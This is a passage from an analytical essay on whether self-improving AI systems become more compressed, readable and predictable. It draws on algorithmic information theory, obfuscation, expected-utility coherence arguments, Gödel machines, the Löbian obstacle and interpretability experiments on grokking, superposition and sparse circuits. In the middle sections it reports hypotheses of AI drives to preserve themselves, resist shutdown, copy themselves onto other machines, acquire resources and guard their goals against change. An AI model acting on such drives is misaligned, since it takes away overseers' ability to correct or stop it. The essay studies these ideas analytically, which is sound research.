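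A shortest program can be easy to understand. For example, a program that prints a million zeros can be a single line that anyone can follow. For programs this small, the fixed amount in the formula outweighs the other terms. Real systems are also far larger than their minimum size, and some ways of searching for programs tend to make them longer for no benefit, a problem known as bloat.

Another gap in the argument is that short statements about an incompressible text can still be true. Incompressibility only rules out a short description from which one could regenerate the exact text. A list of a million winning lottery numbers is close to incompressible, yet somebody who knows what the list is understands it as well as they need to. An auditor who wants to know whether a program ever sends data over the internet may likewise need much less than a full description. The mathematics makes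 complete understanding of a very large elegant program look hopeless, but it doesn't rule out partial understanding.

### Minimising as obfuscation

Cryptographers have exact definitions of what it means to make a program unintelligible, and perfect streamlining satisfies one of them. They usually treat a program as a Boolean circuit, an arrangement of gates for AND, OR and NOT. Barak and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2001, define an indistinguishability obfuscator as a procedure O that turns any circuit C into a circuit O(C) that computes the same function and isn't too much larger. It must also ensure that if C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell O(C₁) from O(C₂) with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

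They point out that such a procedure exists if it can take any amount of time. It goes through all circuits of C's size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as C. The output depends only on the size and the function, so C₁ and C₂ produce the same circuit, and nobody can tell from it which one was the input. Goldwasser and Rothblum instead use the smallest equivalent circuit, taking the first in order if there is a tie, and the same argument applies. A perfect streamliner would therefore be an obfuscator in this sense, even if nobody had built it to hide anything.

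Minimising a circuit hides where it came from. Suppose one engineer builds a circuit from neat, repeated blocks and another builds an equally large tangle that does the same job. Minimisation turns both into the same circuit, so nobody can tell from the result which engineer used the blocks. The neat design may have made the first circuit easy to understand, but that advantage survives only if the smallest circuit happens to share the design.

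Goldwasser and Rothblum wanted a definition that made clearer what a reader could learn from an obfuscated program. They call an obfuscator O best-possible if, for every efficient learner L, there is an efficient simulator S such that L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are indistinguishable whenever the circuits C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function. A reader can therefore efficiently learn nothing from the obfuscated circuit that they couldn't also efficiently learn from any circuit of the original's size that computes the same function.

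Minimisation meets this stricter definition if P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that. If they are right, minimisation might reveal too much. For example, if a long logical formula is false for every combination of inputs, its smallest equivalent is just "false". Someone reading the long formula might search for years without discovering this, but it is obvious from the minimised one. If P = NP, the reader could also have discovered it quickly from the long formula, so minimising reveals nothing extra. Minimising a program can therefore remove useful information about how it was designed while exposing what it does.

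An ordered binary decision diagram is a restricted kind of program, a flowchart that checks the bits of its input in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and for diagrams of reasonable size a computer can find it quickly. Goldwasser and Rothblum show, without any unproven assumption, that replacing a diagram with its smallest form is a perfect best-possible obfuscation, meaning that no other diagram for the same function would hide more. But if the diagram accepts only the password 101, its smallest form checks for a 1, then a 0, then a 1, and anyone can read off the password. For a simple function like this one, the smallest form may also be the clearest.

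These definitions compare the obfuscations of equivalent circuits that start out the same size. They don't imply that a circuit with 100 gates is harder to read than a circuit with 1,000 gates that computes the same thing, which is closer to what step 3 is about. The reader in the definitions is also an efficient algorithm, which could analyse in a second something that might baffle a person. Barak and colleagues' main result is that, on a standard cryptographic assumption, rewriting can't hide the original code of some programs. They construct artificial examples whose original code an algorithm can efficiently recover from any equivalent program, including a streamlined one.

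### Compression as understanding

The best argument for step 3 also comes from Chaitin. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, Chaitin (2002) argues that comprehension is compression. We understand facts by deriving many of them from a few assumptions, and a scientific theory is like a program that calculates observations. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who argued in 1686 that a law of nature has to be simpler than the data it explains, because otherwise any data at all would obey some law. *Epistemology as Information Theory* calls an elegant program "the best theory for its output". On this view, a system that compresses itself is working out the theory of its own behaviour, and people could learn that theory by reading the compressed program.

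Programmers often make code both shorter and clearer when they tidy it. For example, they might replace a calculation that appears in five places with one function. The sorting program improved in the same way when a single rule replaced its table of 1,000 stored answers. As long as a program contains repetition that a rule could capture, a smaller version can easily be more readable.

The argument weakens as programs get larger. An elegant program is a theory of its output, but understanding the program requires a theory of the program, and because the program is incompressible, no complete theory of it is much shorter than the program itself. People can learn all of a program that fits on a page, as physics students learn Newton's laws, but for one that runs to billions of bits they need summaries, which have to leave things out. The worry about self-improving AI mostly concerns very large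 programs, where the argument is less convincing.

*Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that self-improving systems would end up unreadable. According to the essay, a fairly short algorithm for intelligence could be written, but it would learn and modify itself until "eventually it looks like noise". The essay draws on Blum's theorem, the fact that maximally compressed objects can't be compressed further, and Shane Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. It also cites deep learning, where simple training procedures produce very complicated networks, some of which store several features in the same neurons (superposition).

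The author presents this as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", and admits that the more rigorous reasons tend to apply less widely. This seems right, because Blum's theorem covers specially constructed functions, and Chaitin's argument that a system would look like noise applies only if the system is close to maximally compressed. Legg's result is more relevant, since a general-purpose AI has to predict a complicated world. But it shows only that a capable predictor must contain a lot of information, which could still be well organised. An encyclopaedia, for example, contains a lot of information but is easy to use, largely because it has headings and an index, which add length that compression aims to remove.

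One commenter on the essay reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics, by asking whether an AI's source code would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If the code contained that fact and everything else the AI needed to know, it would be enormous and probably inscrutable. If it didn't, it would have to be a learning algorithm that discovered such facts. That algorithm could be short and legible, but GPT-3's learning algorithm was too, and that did little to help anyone read the resulting network.

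Another commenter is more hopeful about structure, and suggests that AIs could consist of compact programs that engineers can combine and decompose mathematically, which would preserve much of their organisation. But the commenter doubts this would be enough to make the AIs predictable, because even very simple systems can behave in complex ways, and more so if they can modify themselves.

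## What theory says about whether self-improvement makes aims and actions predictable

Someone who can't read a program may still predict what it will do, just as people predict each other without knowing how the other's brain works. Several writers have argued that self-improvement would make a system easier to predict by leaving it with one consistent set of aims. If they are right, step 4 of the claim (that a lean or readable system is easier to predict) could hold for a lean system even if its code were unreadable.

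### Goldfish and butterflies

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay that creating minds smarter than ours would be a "singularity", a point beyond which nobody could foresee events, and that people would understand what followed no better than goldfish understand us. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected replies from about a dozen writers, and the claim they criticised most was that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

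The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that a superintelligence would get its values from its creators, unless they made a serious mistake, and that those values would then determine what the world looked like. He pictured the future as a small number of tracks, each ending in the state of the world that best satisfied some value. Anyone who knew what the most influential people of the time valued could narrow the future down to a few of these tracks. He conceded that someone who knew the value might still not know the outcome, since it might be very hard to work out, for example, which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

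Hanson's reply was about understanding in general. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can already reason about many kinds of mind, including ones more capable than their own. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. He expected the future to be gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has been, with no point at which foresight suddenly fails.

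Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He restated his claim more mildly, saying that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress, though his intuition still favoured the strong version. He also described a kind of superhuman mind he had come to find more plausible. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, but its enormous unconscious processing would make it seem extraordinarily intuitive. People might be able to follow such a mind's decisions and still have no idea where its hunches came from.

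Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument on a mailing list. Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people fairly well at the level of detail that matters to insects. Butterflies avoid some of the people who would catch them by keeping away from large animals, and cockroaches survive well in kitchens. We might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond ours. This seems true, but such predictions would be very limited. The butterfly's rule doesn't distinguish people from cows, and the butterfly can't use it to predict that someone will build a road through the meadow.

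Bostrom's reply comes closest to supporting step 4, but it relies on a mind having definite, stable values. Bostrom mostly assumed this in 1998, and Omohundro offered an argument for it in 2007.

### Paying to go round in circles

One might expect self-improving systems to be the least predictable of all, since a person who understands today's version may not understand tomorrow's. Omohundro argues that they would in fact converge on a standard design, the rational agent of economic theory. Such an agent has a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and it has probabilities for what each action would lead to. It picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

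EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) u(o),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the theory in the 1940s, started from axioms that a rational agent ought to accept. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey such axioms, so he based his argument on vulnerabilities instead. He defines a vulnerability as anything that makes a system use up resources with no benefit by its own standards.

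His main example is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. In his version the agent loses time and energy by acting on these preferences, but the loss is easier to see in money. Suppose each trip costs $10, the agent will pay up to $15 to get to a city it prefers, and it starts in Palo Alto with $300. It drives to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, where it has $270 and again wants to be in San Francisco. After thirty trips it is in Palo Alto with no money.

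No utility function over cities could produce this behaviour. It would have to satisfy u(Palo Alto) > u(Berkeley) > u(San Francisco) > u(Palo Alto), which would make u(Palo Alto) greater than itself.

Inconsistent beliefs about probability cause similar losses. Suppose an agent thinks each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning, so it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if that horse wins. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.20 and pay out $1 whichever horse wins. According to Omohundro, a system with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as though it maximised expected utility. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory in much the same way. In its version of the circular case, the agent makes the first two swaps for free and pays only a small sum for the last, so it can lose money even over a very slight preference.

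People and animals have had plenty of time to become rational in this sense but haven't, and Omohundro argues that this is because evolution corrects only the mistakes that actually come up. He remembers a bird whose ancestors had never encountered car bumpers. It mistook its reflection in one for a rival and flew at it for hours a day for a month. Competitors in a market also correct only the flaws they are currently exploiting, as Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk*. A self-improving AI could look for flaws that nobody had exploited yet, and it would have a reason to fix each one as long as the repair didn't take too many resources. It might start out as a neural network or a theorem prover, but on this argument it would end up close to the rational agent. An observer could then predict its behavior by working out which available action would most increase its expected utility.

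### Whether the theorem rules anything out

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises expected utility, even if it only ever twitches. Knowing only that a system maximises expected utility therefore doesn't rule out any course of action.

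The same defense applies to the driver. If the agent enjoys the round trip, it spent the $30 on something it values and has lost nothing. An observer can call the loop a waste only if they already know that the agent cares about where it is and not how it got there.

Shah is right about the theorem, but his objection is less damaging to Omohundro's practical argument, which is about systems that have goals in the outside world and need time, energy or money to achieve them. A habit of wasting money is a real problem for such a system. But the prediction then comes from the assumption about the system's goals, and the theorem only makes it more formal.

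Katja Grace replied to Shah in 2021 that there is still a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if coherence doesn't guarantee it. For example, a purchasing agent might have one rule that favours keeping plenty of stock and another that favours low spending. As a result, it orders goods every Monday and cancels them every Tuesday, for a fee. If it notices this and can change itself, both rules give it a reason to settle how much stock is worth how much money, and it will then pursue that balance more consistently than it pursued anything before. It could also become coherent by coming to value ordering and cancelling for their own sake, but neither of its existing rules favours that. The pressure therefore exists for systems that already care somewhat about outcomes, but Grace's argument doesn't show how far it would push any given system.

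A different objection concerns the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two outcomes or like them exactly equally. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defends this axiom by arguing that a system might have to choose between any two outcomes. But an agent can choose without having a preference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation without ever filling them.

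Suppose an agent has no preference between Berkeley and San Francisco, and an extra $10 with either wouldn't give it one. (If it liked them exactly equally, $10 would.) The agent is in Berkeley with $100 and accepts a free ride to San Francisco. The driver then offers to take it back for $10. It has no preference between San Francisco with $100 and Berkeley with $90, so it might accept again and end up where it started with $10 less. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Because it gave up Berkeley with $100, it would refuse Berkeley with $90, so nobody could take its money through trades like these.

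An observer trying to predict the agent would therefore need to know its history as well as its preferences. Two agents with identical preferences could both be in San Francisco with $100, and the one that came from Berkeley would refuse the lift while the one that had been in San Francisco all along might accept. A self-modifying system might fill the gaps in its preferences simply to avoid having to remember everything it had turned down, but whether that was worthwhile would depend on how burdensome the remembering was. Bales (2023) concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails, though he thinks the way it fails is a useful guide to modelling advanced AI.

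Some inconsistencies may not be worth repairing. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or has a policy of never betting. It may even save effort by keeping them, since finding and fixing an inconsistency can take more effort than the inconsistency wastes. One should therefore expect a self-improving system to be consistent where inconsistencies come up often and waste a lot, and to keep some quirks elsewhere. Researchers can measure how consistently present-day models behave.

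### Forecasting the winner but not the moves

Even a perfectly coherent system with a known utility function would be predictable only in some respects. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Someone inspecting Deep Blue might discover that it searched for winning positions and avoided losing ones, but couldn't discover that it would beat Kasparov.

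Forecasting the winner takes evidence about skill as well as aims, and chess players have a formula for it. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent, about 0.76 with a 200-point advantage, 0.91 with 400 points, and 0.99 with 800. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and narrowly won the second in 1997, so knowing that it was trying to win helped little in forecasting the result. The best programs are now so much stronger than any human that the result of a match between them and a human is hardly in doubt.

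Meanwhile, the moves have become harder for a human spectator to guess, because a stronger program finds more moves the spectator would never have considered. So greater skill can make it easier for an observer to predict that a system will succeed but harder to predict how it will do so.

Chess is a misleadingly reassuring example, because everybody knows what checkmate looks like and nobody minds what happens to the pieces along the way. Suppose a city gives a very capable system the aim of reducing traffic delays. A forecaster could be confident that delays would fall, but might have no idea whether the system would retime the lights, close half the roads or make driving so unpleasant that people stayed at home. Residents would care about those differences.

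Bostrom does think that some of a system's behaviour is predictable without knowing its final goals, because nearly any goal gives it reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Omohundro gives the example of a carelessly designed chess-playing robot, which would resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess, and would try to copy itself on to other machines. Bostrom argues that such predictions get better as the agent becomes more intelligent, since it is then likelier to recognise what would help it. But he adds that we can predict only that the agent will pursue these intermediate goals, not how. It might use a clever and counterintuitive plan, perhaps one that relied on undiscovered physics. This forecast is more informative than the butterfly's, but of the same general kind.

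### Which aims the system ends up with

An observer can predict a coherent system from its aims only by knowing what they are, and the argument for convergence doesn't identify them. The agent that drives in circles, for example, can stop by reversing any one of its three preferences. If it reverses its preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, it will settle in Berkeley. If it reverses its preference for Berkeley over San Francisco, it will settle in San Francisco. If it reverses its preference for San Francisco over Palo Alto, it will settle in Palo Alto. All three results are rational, so someone who watched the agent beforehand could predict that it would eventually stop driving in circles, but not which city it would settle in.

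Real systems would have many more conflicts than this one, each with several possible resolutions. Omohundro recognises this problem and warns that sufficiently advanced AIs will want an explicit utility function and will choose one themselves if their designers haven't supplied it.

There is a good argument that a system that has settled on a utility function will try to keep it. The system evaluates every possible change to itself with its current utility function, and a future version with different aims would usually do worse by that measure. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. They add the condition that the AI must correctly foresee what a modification would do to it. This is difficult for a system that doesn't understand its own parts.

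Even a system with perfect foresight might sometimes change its aims. Omohundro mentions a utility function that refers to itself, such as one satisfied only when its own stored copy reads zero. He also credits Carl Shulman with the point that an agent might acquire a taste for revenge, and let others see it, to deter them. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would be willing to deal with it. An outsider could, at least in principle, work out the reasons for these changes.

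The exception most relevant to streamlining is that a system might delete part of its utility function if storing or processing that part took too many resources relative to the chance of ever needing it. Both writers accept this, though Omohundro thinks it unlikely to matter much. Suppose a medical system has detailed preferences about how to ration a vaccine in a pandemic, and deletes them after years without one. Its remaining aims would be simpler and easier for an auditor to read, but nobody could any longer predict what it would do in a pandemic, and its past behaviour would be no guide.

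In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) expects an AI's values to drift before they are preserved. He expects that, by default, researchers without deep insight will build an AI that at first improves itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable overall, but some may also shift its values. Eventually it becomes capable enough to guarantee that further changes leave its values alone, and from then on they are frozen. On this view, the AI's aims are hard to forecast early on, when people might still be able to correct them. Later they become extremely stable, but they are whatever aims the drift produced.

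The amount of drift would depend partly on how long the haphazard phase lasts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests it could be long. Like Yampolskiy's self-optimising program, an AI might improve itself in one respect and then run out of improvements to make, so machines might take over their own improvement one piece at a time, with people still involved. More changes could then accumulate before any came with a guarantee, but people would also have more opportunities to check what the system was aiming at.

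Yudkowsky hoped instead for an AI that never made a change that might alter its values, with a guarantee that those values would stay the same through a billion modifications in a row. He wanted the guarantee to cover the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, not the consequences of those actions in the world. The aims of every later version would therefore be predictable, but its actions would be as hard to predict as Deep Blue's chess moves.

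### A machine that waits for a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 a design that comes with a guarantee of roughly this sort. His Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the machine works on its task while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its surroundings and its utility function. If the search comes across a possible rewrite p, the machine adopts it once it has proved that

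E[U | switch to p now] > E[U | keep searching],

where U is the utility that the machine will collect over the rest of its life. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding something better later, so the machine has to show that switching beats waiting. The rewrite can replace any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

Yudkowsky and colleagues describe Gödel machines as "theoretical toy systems" that make provably optimal improvements given certain assumptions. The machine's proofs are only as good as its axioms. It may be feasible to write accurate axioms for a computer chip, but much less so for customers or the weather. The machine also skips any rewrite whose value it can't prove, even a useful one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which borrows the name, tests its changes on benchmarks instead of using proofs.

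An observer of a Gödel machine can predict almost everything about the next version's aims but almost nothing about its form. If the axioms are true, each rewrite serves the utility function that was in force before it, so the aims carry over except in odd cases like the ones above. The observer doesn't know when the next version will arrive, or whether it will arrive at all, because the search may never find a proof. They also don't know whether it will be half as long as the present version or ten times as long, or whether they will be able to read it. The condition for switching depends only on utility, so the machine will adopt an incomprehensible rewrite as readily as a clear one. As with the proofs that Omohundro wanted for generated code, the observer could rely on the new version without being able to read it.

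### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Proofs run into a difficulty when a system wants to hand over to a successor that will make its own decisions. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a consistent mathematical theory strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that if T proves

□φ → φ,

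then T already proves φ. In other words, T can't establish in general that whatever it proves is true. It can do so only for the statements it is able to prove anyway. If φ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem yields Gödel's famous result that T can't prove its own consistency.

Suppose an agent reasons in T and presses a button only when it has proved that pressing it is safe. It considers building a faster successor that reasons in T and follows the same rule. The agent can prove that if the successor presses a button b, then T proves that b is safe. To approve the successor, it must also prove that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe, or □safe(b) → safe(b). By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for buttons it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to prove the safety of every button the successor might press, which is the work the successor was meant to take over.

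The Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, is that an agent that trusts its own proofs when it acts on them can't approve a successor for acting on proofs of exactly the same kind. One way round it is to build successors that reason in a slightly weaker theory, since a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. An agent that began with a hundred levels of strength to spare could approve a hundred generations. An observer could then confidently predict that the next version would be able to prove less than the present one, which is an undesirable result for self-improvement. Later researchers found ways to relax the problem. For example, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed in 2016 that a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can come to trust its own future probabilities to a considerable extent.

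The obstacle doesn't stop systems that never demand a proof in the first place, and that includes every self-improving system in practical use. They try a change, run some tests and keep it if the results are good. The drawback of testing is that small risks add up. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about the 2013 paper, explains that the purpose of something like proof was never to feel absolutely safe. The purpose was to avoid running a fresh, independent risk of catastrophe with each modification. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a system's aims, the chance that they would survive a million changes would be

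(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

An observer could be almost certain that the next version of a system would keep its current aims, yet conclude that the millionth version would probably have different ones, because small independent risks accumulate over many changes. In practice, the risks might not be independent. One good method of checking could protect every change, but a flaw in that method could let the same kind of corruption through every time.

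A system that can't be sure its successor would keep its aims might also decide not to build one. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself has much the same reasons to fear more capable systems, including those its own improvement would create, as people have to fear advanced AI. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. Omohundro argues nearly the opposite, that a capable system would find a way around any barrier to improving itself. Both assume that the system cares about its present aims, but they disagree about whether it could change itself without putting those aims at risk. If Salib is right, the best forecast is that such a system won't build a next version. Its developers still might, and the system's wish to keep its aims would then be a poor guide to the new version's aims.

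## Experiments on what trained networks discard and what becomes readable

The best experimental evidence for the claim comes from a small network that learned one task in two ways and then lost the clumsier way. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind today's language models. Its task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 comes to 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

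### Addition on a clock

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does the sum. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the right answer, every cosine is 1. One value of k would not be enough. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, which is almost as good as the right one. With k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so the sum rules it out.

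Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could track the two methods separately through training. Removing the five frequencies from a partly trained network's output showed how well it did from memory, and removing everything else showed how far the rotation method had developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation method grew, but accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. The network began to do well on new pairs only between 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded. Those answers had apparently been masking a method that already worked.

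Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers during training. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the memorised part. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never switched to the rotation method. Step 1 of the claim (that a system has reason to remove surplus structure) therefore held here because researchers had penalised large weights.

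Step 3, that what remains is easier to read, also held. The finished network had so little left outside the five frequencies that deleting all the other components of its output cut its error by 70%. But the network was readable only to someone who knew to convert its weights into frequencies, and the analysis still took a lot of manual work for one very simple task.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same phases, including the clean-up, in networks that learned other operations from group theory, the branch of algebra that includes clock addition.

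### When memorising is cheaper

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained why the general method won, and their explanation also predicts when it will lose. Training minimises

L = (error on the training data) + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Each extra training example is one more thing for a memorising circuit to store, so its weights have to grow. A general circuit already covers the new example and can stay as it is. There should therefore be a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient, with memorisation cheaper below it.

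To measure how large the weights must be for pure memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule could produce. As predicted, the weights needed for a given level of confidence grew with the amount of data, while those needed by the general circuit stayed the same size. They then took a network that had already learned the general method and kept training it on a small subset of the same data. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, which they called "ungrokking". The strength of weight decay did not affect the network's final accuracy. They also trained 200 networks on close to the critical amount of data, and at least six settled on a mixture of memorisation and the general method, with middling accuracy.

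Ungrokking is a serious problem for the claim because the same pressure that had removed the table of answers later removed the rule. Similarly, the sorting program's table of 1,000 results was worth keeping because storing answers is efficient when there are few of them. A self-improving system that kept retraining on a narrow set of tests might replace a general method with a list of answers, which would make it harder to predict on everything outside the tests.

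The strength of weight decay also affects when, and whether, networks generalise. *Omnigrok* (2022) found that networks took longer to generalise when weight decay was weaker, and that very strong weight decay disrupted training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) similarly found that networks learned successfully in a range of weight decay between one where they only memorised and one where they collapsed. It also reports that the network's attention heads, which control how much it draws on each earlier input, became nearly identical around the time of the jump in accuracy, then grew apart again while accuracy held. This suggests that a network's internals can keep changing after its behaviour has settled.

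These networks are all tiny, and it's unclear how much of this carries over to large ones. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter there too, but they point out that clock addition is unusual in having only two kinds of solution, an efficient one that is learned slowly and an inefficient one that is learned quickly. A language model needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably vary widely in efficiency, with no sharp division between them. Any clean-up would then be gradual and partial. Much of what a language model has to know also doesn't follow from a rule. The capital of Mongolia, for example, has to be memorised, so weight decay can't replace it with something simpler. Grokking also sometimes happens without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for this.

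### Five features in two dimensions

The clock network had more room than it needed, because its answers depended on about ten directions in the joint activity of 512 neurons. Most networks of practical interest have far more to represent than they have room for, and saving space makes those networks harder to read.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this with networks small enough to draw. A feature, for them, is a property of the input that is useful to represent, such as a floppy ear in a picture of a dog. One of their networks receives the strengths of five features as a list x, squeezes them into two numbers h, and tries to recover the original five:

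h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a grid of weights that gives each feature an arrow in a two-dimensional plane, b is a list of adjustments, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the errors, counting those on important features more heavily.

When all five features are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and discards the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five, and their arrows form a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

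A simplified version, in which each feature is either on (1) or off (0), shows the drawback. The features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and the arrows are about 1.2 units long. Switching on feature 1 gives a raw reading of 1.45 for itself, 0.45 for each of its neighbours, and −1.17 for the two on the far side. If b subtracts 0.45 from each reading and ReLU sets negative values to 0, the result is exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest. But if features 1 and 3 are both on, they suppress each other and both read 0, while feature 2, which is off, reads 0.45.

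If such errors are rare enough, they do less harm than ignoring three of the features, which would lose those features every time. If each feature is on 10% of the time, two or more are on together in about 8% of cases. At 1%, this falls to about one case in a thousand.

The loss is much greater for a person trying to read the network. Neither of the two numbers in h can be interpreted by itself, because both depend on several features. Features also get mixed when networks calculate with them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which takes two neurons per feature if none are shared. Each neuron served one feature when features were common, but every neuron served several when each feature was present only one time in a thousand.

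The most important features get space of their own and the others share, much as one would expect from Omohundro's resource balance principle. Elhage and colleagues could remove the superposition from their toy networks by penalising activity in the hidden layer, but the networks then made larger errors. They suspected that a large language model would lose a lot of performance, because many of the features it represents are rare. They also saw a possible way to avoid this loss, which depends on neurons being scarce. The real constraint is computation, and some designs have many neurons but use only a few for any given input.

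Elhage and colleagues said they didn't know how far their results applied to real networks. Later work has mostly refined their findings. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) confirms that features interfere more as a toy network packs more of them into the same space, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that weight decay changes the amount of superposition. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), where all features matter equally, networks can pass through an intermediate state in which some features overlap and others are still missing.

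The main practical response has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one recognisable feature. The dictionary has many more entries than the layer it describes has dimensions, so the readable version takes up more space than the original.

### Networks with most of their connections missing

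In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the mixing. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They let all the weights be nonzero at first, then gradually reduced the number allowed. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

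They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still perform it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the closing mark should go.

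Another circuit provides some of the best evidence for step 4, that a readable system is easier to predict. It determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. To do this, it averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. From this, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. As a rough illustration, two open brackets in 10 symbols average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Two open brackets in 40 symbols average only 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read.

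An observer who knew only that the model was trying to write correct Python would have predicted the right bracket in every case, and so would have missed the model's errors. Reading the circuit let researchers predict where the model would fail.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of working weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of working weights. More complicated tasks still produced circuits with mixed neurons, and even simple tasks each took about a day of a researcher's time. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense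 ones.

These models have very few connections but use a lot of computation. A self-improving system trying to save computing time would therefore choose the dense, tangled network, though it would choose the readable one if it were trying to save connections. On present hardware, saving computation is worth much more, so this experiment counts against the claim that self-improving systems would become more transparent, even though it shows that having few connections makes a network easier to understand.

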